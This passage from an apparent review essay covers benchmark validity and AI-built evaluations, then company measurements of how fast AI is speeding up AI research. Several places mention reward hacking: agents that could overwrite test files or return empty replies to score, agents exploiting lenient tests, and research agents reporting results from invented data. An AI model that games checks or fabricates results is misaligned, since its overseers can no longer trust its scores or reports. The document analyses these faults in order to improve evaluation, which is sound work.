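- Validate. The pipeline runs all the tests before and after the human fix, and keeps the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing. It repeats this three times to weed out tests with unstable results.
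- Filter. Three model judges read the issue, and the pipeline drops the task if any of them finds the issue too unclear to work from.
- Label. One of the three judges then tags the remaining tasks with faults they may still have.

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from suitable projects | 583,809 |
| The project installs, and the human fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
| The judges find the issue clear enough | 33,049 |
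| Three runs give the same results | 32,079 |

Only 5.5% of the candidates became tasks. Most of the rest failed at the set-up step, where the agent had one attempt per project and succeeded on about one in five. The low yield mattered little because using the model to set up nearly 22,000 projects cost only about $1,900.

The scripts and the parser make up an evaluation harness, so the set-up step also tests how well an agent can write one. Badertdinov and colleagues tested this on 103 tasks that people had set up by hand. An attempt counted as correct if exactly the same tests went from failing to passing as in the human version. With the best settings, 27.1% of single attempts were correct, and 62.7% of the tasks had at least one correct attempt out of ten.

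The 62.7% is hard to achieve in practice because a developer without the human version can't easily tell which of ten set-ups is right. Badertdinov and colleagues list incomplete set-ups that look plausible among the common failures. The agent ran on an open model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Badertdinov and colleagues tested the judges on 1,699 issues that people had rated for clarity. With the pipeline's prompt, a single judge caught only 10% of the issues that people had called unclear, though it was right about 83% of the issues it flagged. Dropping a task when any of three judges objects should catch more, but many unclear tasks probably remain.

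When the team ran seven models on 300 of the finished tasks, some correct fixes failed because the tests required a function name that was not in the issue. Other tasks relied on web pages the agent might not be able to open. The labels seem to identify such faults. Within three attempts, GLM 4.7, one of the seven models, solved 34% of a sample of tasks labelled clean, compared with 6% of a similar sample labelled faulty. Part of that gap could arise because hard tasks are more likely to look faulty.

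Nobody checks the tasks one by one, but people wrote most of what the score depends on: the issue, the tests and the fix that proves the tests can be passed. Another set of more than 120,000 tasks uses problem descriptions written by a model instead. A model judge flagged 23% of 509 sampled descriptions as giving away some details of the solution, but only 2.4% as giving away the solution itself.

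### Writing behavioural tests from a description

Many questions about a model's behaviour have no existing tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes tests from a description of the behaviour. Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs, whereas Petri, the auditing tool in the August alignment study, explores a model's behaviour broadly.

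Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model encourages a user's delusions. She describes the behaviour and can add example conversations. One agent works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear. Another invents scenarios, and a third acts them out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the output of any tools. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score 7 or higher.

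Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. To check whether Bloom measures what it should, they told Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as promoting themselves, and compared them with unaltered models. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the unaltered ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the unaltered model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects obvious behaviour, but a habit a model picks up in training may be subtler than one it has been told to adopt.

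The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 judge models. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. It is likely to be at the lower end, because the team chose Opus 4.1 for doing best on these same conversations and had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

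Scores also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. For one of the odd behaviours, increasing cheerfulness, the scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by about 6 points with most models in that role, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A Bloom score therefore means little without the settings that produced it, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to always report both.

Most of the remaining human work comes at the start, when the researcher has to describe the behaviour precisely, read sample conversations and adjust the settings until the scenarios capture what she meant. If she skips this, Bloom will still produce a number, but it may not measure the behaviour she intended.

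### What benchmark validity means

Benchmark validity is how far a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which people use to draw conclusions about multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer short school mathematics word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct ones.

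A model's score on school maths problems can be a poor measure of its mathematical reasoning. The problems cover only a small part of such reasoning, and the model may have seen them in training. It may also reason correctly but write its answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. In PostTrainBench, wrongly formatted answers lowered the base models' scores.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

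| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want. The shares are also approximate, because agreement was only moderate when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers. Even so, the 16.0% is very low, and without an estimate of uncertainty a reader can't tell whether a 2-point lead is more than luck.

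A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order and agree more than tests of different properties.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. This fits the August alignment study, where methods tuned to one jailbreak benchmark made almost no difference on others. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning and knowledge tests agreed with each other about as well as tests of the same ability did. This may be partly because large, recent models are better at nearly everything, so even valid tests of different abilities would rank models similarly.

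The clearest case is the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, whose rankings matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. A developer who improves a model's reasoning could therefore report a reduction in bias even if the model's bias had not fallen.

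### Scoring errors in benchmarks for agents

Agents are harder to score than models that answer questions, because they produce code, edited files or changes to a database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements for benchmarks that test agents. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that the score correctly reflects whether the agent succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

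| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success when the request is impossible | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench (GPU kernels) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
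| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score on browser tasks 28 points too low |

The first two rows give what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, so they don't show that real agents' scores were inflated by that much. But the empty replies scored higher than an agent running GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. The KernelBench figure describes actual results, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer.

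OSWorld shows that a benchmark can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Its scoring program looked for particular elements on live websites, and 13 of its 46 browser problems broke when the sites were redesigned. An agent could then complete one of these tasks and still be marked as failing.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. CVE-Bench had counted one kind of database attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database never ran it. Fixing this and other faults reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 points.

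### How SWE-bench Verified was built and audited

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue without seeing the tests. The change must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that nothing else broke.

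The original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged every fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more careful audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs.

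They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one fix had resolved three separate issues, and the agent was told about only one but had to pass the tests for all three.

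The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among those. The faulty tasks it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best models already scored 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real progress.

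Some models nevertheless solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

To look for more of this contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task and try to draw out details they could only have learned in training. A second model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some task descriptions or fixes, sometimes word for word. This shows that all three had seen some of the material in training, but not how much it raised their scores.

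OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same. It argued that further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

### Whether maintainers would merge the solutions

OpenAI's audit concentrated on tests that reject good solutions. METR (2026) measured how often tests accept bad ones. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, about 90% of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a change came from a person or an AI.

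Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the automatic tests. Some solutions were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

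METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found some sign that maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

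Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified therefore make scores too low, while lenient tests and contamination make them too high, and nobody knows the net effect for a given model. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of the error, but not if one of them has seen more of the solutions.

### The same faults in the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

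If that estimate is right, only 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. A model could pass a broken task because the tests were lenient, it guessed an unstated requirement, or it already had the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

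In this second audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was lenient tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

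The agents found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers, but they named lenient tests as the main fault less than half as often. If the agents were overlooking lenient tests, this is worrying, because an agent optimising its score would exploit them. Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so neither figure includes faults that the filter missed.

OpenAI blames the way such benchmarks are made. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. They often do this after a long discussion with the maintainers, so the written issue may leave out what was agreed. SWE-rebench V2 draws on the same kind of material, and its audit of 300 tasks found some of the same faults. Automatic collection can produce far more tasks than people could write, but it can't fill in requirements missing from the written record.

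### Controls in benchmarks of automated research

Benchmarks for research agents have similar problems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, reviewed evaluations of each stage of research, from reading the literature to writing whole papers. (This is a different Zhang from the one who measured the cost of self-improvement.) They ranked the claims that a benchmark can support on five levels:

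1. The output looks plausible.
2. The output is correct according to a defined check.
3. Records of the work show that the agent carried out the steps properly.
4. The result matches the judgement of experts or helps real users.
5. The work is a scientific contribution.

Most of the benchmarks classified in the review reach level 2. A few check the steps, and a few, such as METR's RE-Bench, make a controlled comparison with people. None reaches level 5. Because the review is selective, it can't be used to estimate what share of all benchmarks has each control, but it shows how much a missing control can matter.

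| Control | Benchmark | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate code that runs from code that is right | ScienceAgentBench | 92.2% of programs ran, and 32.4% solved the task |
| Give the agent no data | DiscoveryBench | One model scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 with it |
| State how many attempts count | MLE-bench | 16.9% success with one attempt, 34.1% with eight |
| Compare the paper with the code | AstaBench | 16% of judgements found a step that the paper described but the code or files contradicted |
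| Read the records of the experiments | MLR-Bench | Eight of ten projects reported results from invented or placeholder data |

The DiscoveryBench result raises especially serious doubts about the benchmark's validity. The tasks ask an agent to draw a conclusion from a dataset, but the model could guess the conclusion almost as well from only the question and the description of the data. Without the test that withheld the dataset, a reader would have taken the score as a measure of data analysis.

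Developers also often check a model judge on one quality and then use it for another. In one evaluation of AI-written peer reviews, five experts said which reviews they preferred, but no one had people check the program that scored factual accuracy. Agreement on preference doesn't show that the accuracy scores are right. In MLRC-Bench, ratings of how innovative a method looked had almost no correlation with how well it worked (−0.06).

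### Where an independent reference can come from

If the same AI writes a method and its test, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and writes each test from its own understanding. Its wrong answers will all pass, so it will score 100% instead of 90%. If a separate tester independently misunderstands one task in ten, a wrong answer can pass only when both misunderstand the same task, which happens on average in one task in a hundred.

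Using a different model as the tester gives less independence than this, because models learn from similar data and may share misunderstandings. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of judges, the two that agreed most with each other were both Claude models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

Both of the AI-built evaluations described above relied on human work for their reference. Badertdinov and colleagues had fixes and tests from real projects, and Gupta and colleagues had hand-scored conversations and models with known behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide such a reference more generally:

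- Cases with known answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves every task correctly, to show that each one can be solved. An agent that does nothing should fail, and running one would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.
- Private tasks written for the purpose. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of collecting old changes. For GDPval, its test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, but a model is much less likely to have seen the answers.
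- Separate roles. Zhong and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' checklist in their test of agents on scientific problems. People verified the reproduction of each published baseline, and the researchers validated their auditing agent against human judgement. They also compared the agents with ordinary automatic tuning. By their own account, the main thing missing is a comparison with human researchers.
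- Narrower claims. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, ask developers to state which work activity a benchmark represents, under what conditions, and what finished product it scores. A SWE-bench score supports the claim that an agent can write a change that passes certain tests. It doesn't cover clarifying what the user wants, reviewing other people's code or planning a release.

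The last proposal takes almost no effort and would prevent many of the false conclusions people draw by reading too much into a score, though it doesn't make a test more accurate.

An independent reference can cover a sample of tasks instead of all of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest using samples to estimate the effect of faults that a developer can't remove. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen tasks from the 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2 and found 20 faulty, the true share of faulty tasks would probably lie between 13% and 29%. A random sample would also include tasks that the automatic filters had passed, where a shared mistake would be hidden.

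Human references may become harder to find as agents write more code. METR expects maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more changes. A pipeline that collects tasks from projects where this happens would then take its issues, fixes and tests from AI systems, and a developer could no longer assume that a merged change reflects a person's judgement.

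## Records, interviews and forecasts from AI companies and researchers

Benchmarks and experiments can show what an agent can do, but not whether the company using it is developing better models faster. Only the companies have the records needed to determine that. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some of them, including how long their agents run, how much code the agents write and how much faster staff think they work. Most of these figures measure effort or output, and they are larger than the best available estimate of overall progress, which comes from METR. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

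### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The count includes subagents and agents that run in parallel. A researcher who runs three agents for eight hours has used three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents achieve anything. A faster model that finished the same work in half the time would lower the figure.

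Agent use still grew quickly. Total agent running time was below total human labour until June. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly. By August the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Much of the total therefore probably comes from a minority of heavy users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

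OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

This fits the expectation that agents will take over checkable work first, but counting tokens exaggerates the contrast. A decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for the next experiment may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of the high-level decisions, planning could still be a small share of what they write.

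Agents also seem to remove some everyday delays at OpenAI. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

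### The "research intern" and the goal for 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says its measurements show that it has met it. It defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

The words "under human direction" are important because someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That count includes everything from one-line corrections to saving a task that would otherwise have failed. OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at researchers' requests, and success rates generally rose between January and July. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the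 more open-ended ones.

A system can therefore meet the definition without being able to work alone for a day. The claim is plausible under that definition, but OpenAI both chose the definition and did the measuring.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. A researcher needs much more judgement than an intern because it also has to find tasks worth doing. OpenAI distinguishes this goal from full recursive self-improvement, which the company says it doesn't yet know how to reach safely.

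### Merged code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

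Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how producing 8 times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. Assuming each line was as useful and concise as before 2025, coding agents alone had more than doubled output in all of his models. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A standard formula from economics shows how much depends on the value of a line. Suppose that code and all other work matter equally to research:

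output = √(useful code × other work)

If useful code grows 8 times and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, useful code has grown only 4 times and output has doubled. If only a quarter of the code is useful, output has risen by a factor of about 1.4. The time people spend reviewing the extra code would reduce these gains further, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

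The evidence on quality is mostly opinion. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without correction from the user. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

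"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning here than in the experiments on open research questions. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The task was open-ended in that nobody had told Claude what to look for, but people could easily verify a fix by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

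### Time saved, output and value

When a researcher works faster, the value of her work rises by less than her speed. Suppose she used to do one analysis a day and can now do four. She would have chosen the most useful analysis first. If each further one is worth half as much as the one before, her day's work is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 times as much as before. If using the results then depends on the same limited supply of chips, the company's models improve by even less.

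Survey answers show a similar gap. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

In the same month, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

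The last condition in the question is useful because people also use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported a 50% gain in productivity and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic four years of work only if the company would otherwise have assigned someone to make them, and nobody has estimated their value.

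METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### Randomised trials with developers

The main reason to distrust self-estimates is a trial METR ran in early 2025. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

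METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' result corresponds to working about 1.2 times as fast. The upper end of its interval is 1.6 times, far below the 4 times in Anthropic's poll. But METR considers the later trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit of AI.

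The trial needed developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were not. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, but the developer submits only the seven. The trial would measure a saving of 10%, while the saving across all ten tasks is 31%.

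Measuring time has also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some also said that having AI changed the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so the finished work was not the same with AI as without it.

The trials show that experienced developers can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower, which is a good reason not to treat the figure of 4 times from Anthropic's poll as a measurement. The trials don't refute the poll, because they tested different people with older models and measured time on a given task instead of total output. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

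### Overall progress at Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, though it was less confident than before that the pace had not doubled. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thinks recursive self-improvement may start to become an issue once AI has doubled the pace of progress.

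The private version was less clear-cut. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

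METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

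Other ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if progress has doubled, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make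 highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

This is better evidence than a count of code or a poll, because it concerns the models that the research produced. But as METR (2026) points out, such measures show an acceleration only once a finished model has the new abilities. The evidence also covers mainly well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

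### How faster staff translate into faster progress

The poll and the overall estimate may be consistent, since progress also depends on computing power. How consistent they are depends on how one is converted into the other, and estimates of that conversion differ enormously.

Anthropic had estimated that for overall progress to double, AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then. If AI was making staff 4 times as productive, it would need to make them about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about 5 times as fast, and also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which the author understands to put the figure at around 8 times.

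A true gain of 4 times in March would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling under Redwood Research's conversion, but it should have had a much smaller effect under Anthropic's. METR's later estimate of about 2 fits Redwood Research's conversion better, although staff may have been much faster by October than they were in March. A company that uses Anthropic's conversion could see its researchers become several times faster and still conclude that it was far from the threshold.

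### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, presents this estimate along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing.

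Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind this estimate on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and the 26% is the share rated level 4 ("leads") or above. A model can read far more records than a person can, so the company can repeat the rating often and across many kinds of work. But a model may favour work by models from its own family, and session records may not show how much a researcher had already decided before the session began.

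The share of tasks rated at or above a threshold also depends heavily on how strict the rater is. Suppose the true levels of the tasks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a level, and 26% of them are at 4 or above. A rater stricter by a fifth of a level would report 15%, and one more lenient by the same amount would report 40%. In this example, an average improvement of slightly less than one level would raise the share from 1% to 26%, so such a rise doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

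That would still be a large change in six months, and a slightly biased rater could hardly explain all of it. The increase is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 26%, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way. People could test the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's verdicts.

### Choosing the next step in a research session

Anthropic also tested whether Claude is getting better at deciding what to do, which none of these measures shows. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour while investigating a problem, such as a poor benchmark score. Anthropic showed various Claude models each session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what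 the researcher had done.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points if the results are treated as separate samples of 129 moments each. The true margin is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same moments. The improvement is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

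The 64% score comes only from moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% held for all moments of each kind, the judge would prefer Claude's proposals in most comparisons only if researchers had gone wrong in more than two thirds of them.

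The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out Claude's proposal. A proposal may look better than a known detour and still fail when tried. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal, which is reasonable. A stronger test would use randomly chosen moments and carry out both suggestions in full.

These are also small decisions within an investigation that someone else started. Choosing what to check next when a training run crashes is a useful skill, but it is very different from deciding whether a research programme is worth another six months.

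### What researchers expected in 2024

All eight AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to drive the automation of their work over the next five years. They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents that could implement code and run experiments from a plain-language description, two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One of the eight described a productivity gain of 20% to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit.

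They predicted the order correctly, and the two most optimistic came closest on the pace. Within two years, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were doing much of what those two had predicted would take five. One of the two also thought AI might manage the next big training run. That has happened only in part, since agents now monitor runs but people still decide what goes into them.

Interviewees also named these obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, using long documents, deep reasoning and novelty. Reliability has improved greatly, but the interventions at OpenAI show it is still a problem. One participant asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tests an idea and fails, since either the idea or the agent's code could be at fault. Fable 5.1 ran into this problem when it gave up on SDPO after its own experiments had negative results.

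The results on planning are more surprising. One researcher expected open-ended tasks to be harder to automate, and gave the example of telling an agent that a model scored 75% and leaving it to find a way to reach 80%. Agents now do this routinely, and sometimes very well, because they can use the score to check whether each attempt has helped. The researcher had treated the task as open-ended because nobody specified the method, but in practice a clear measure of success has mattered more than a specified method. Agents still do much worse when they have to work out what success would look like.

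Eight interviews can't represent the whole field, and most participants had little confidence in their predictions. The predictions are still a useful record because the researchers made them before they could know how quickly coding agents would improve.

### Forecasts that depend on judgement

Forecasts for the next few years differ mainly on whether AI's skill at tasks with checkable results will extend to research judgement. If it doesn't, the time humans take to make the remaining decisions will limit the overall speedup, as described by Amdahl's law. Otherwise, computing power will become the main limit.

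Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because judgement can't come from more training or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and expects at least the second future. It argues that "research taste" may be just another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

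Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good taste, because each person could direct far more work. This argument is less convincing, because the time people need for their own part of the work would still limit the speedup. The speedup could be very large, but it would eventually level off unless AI also reduced that time.

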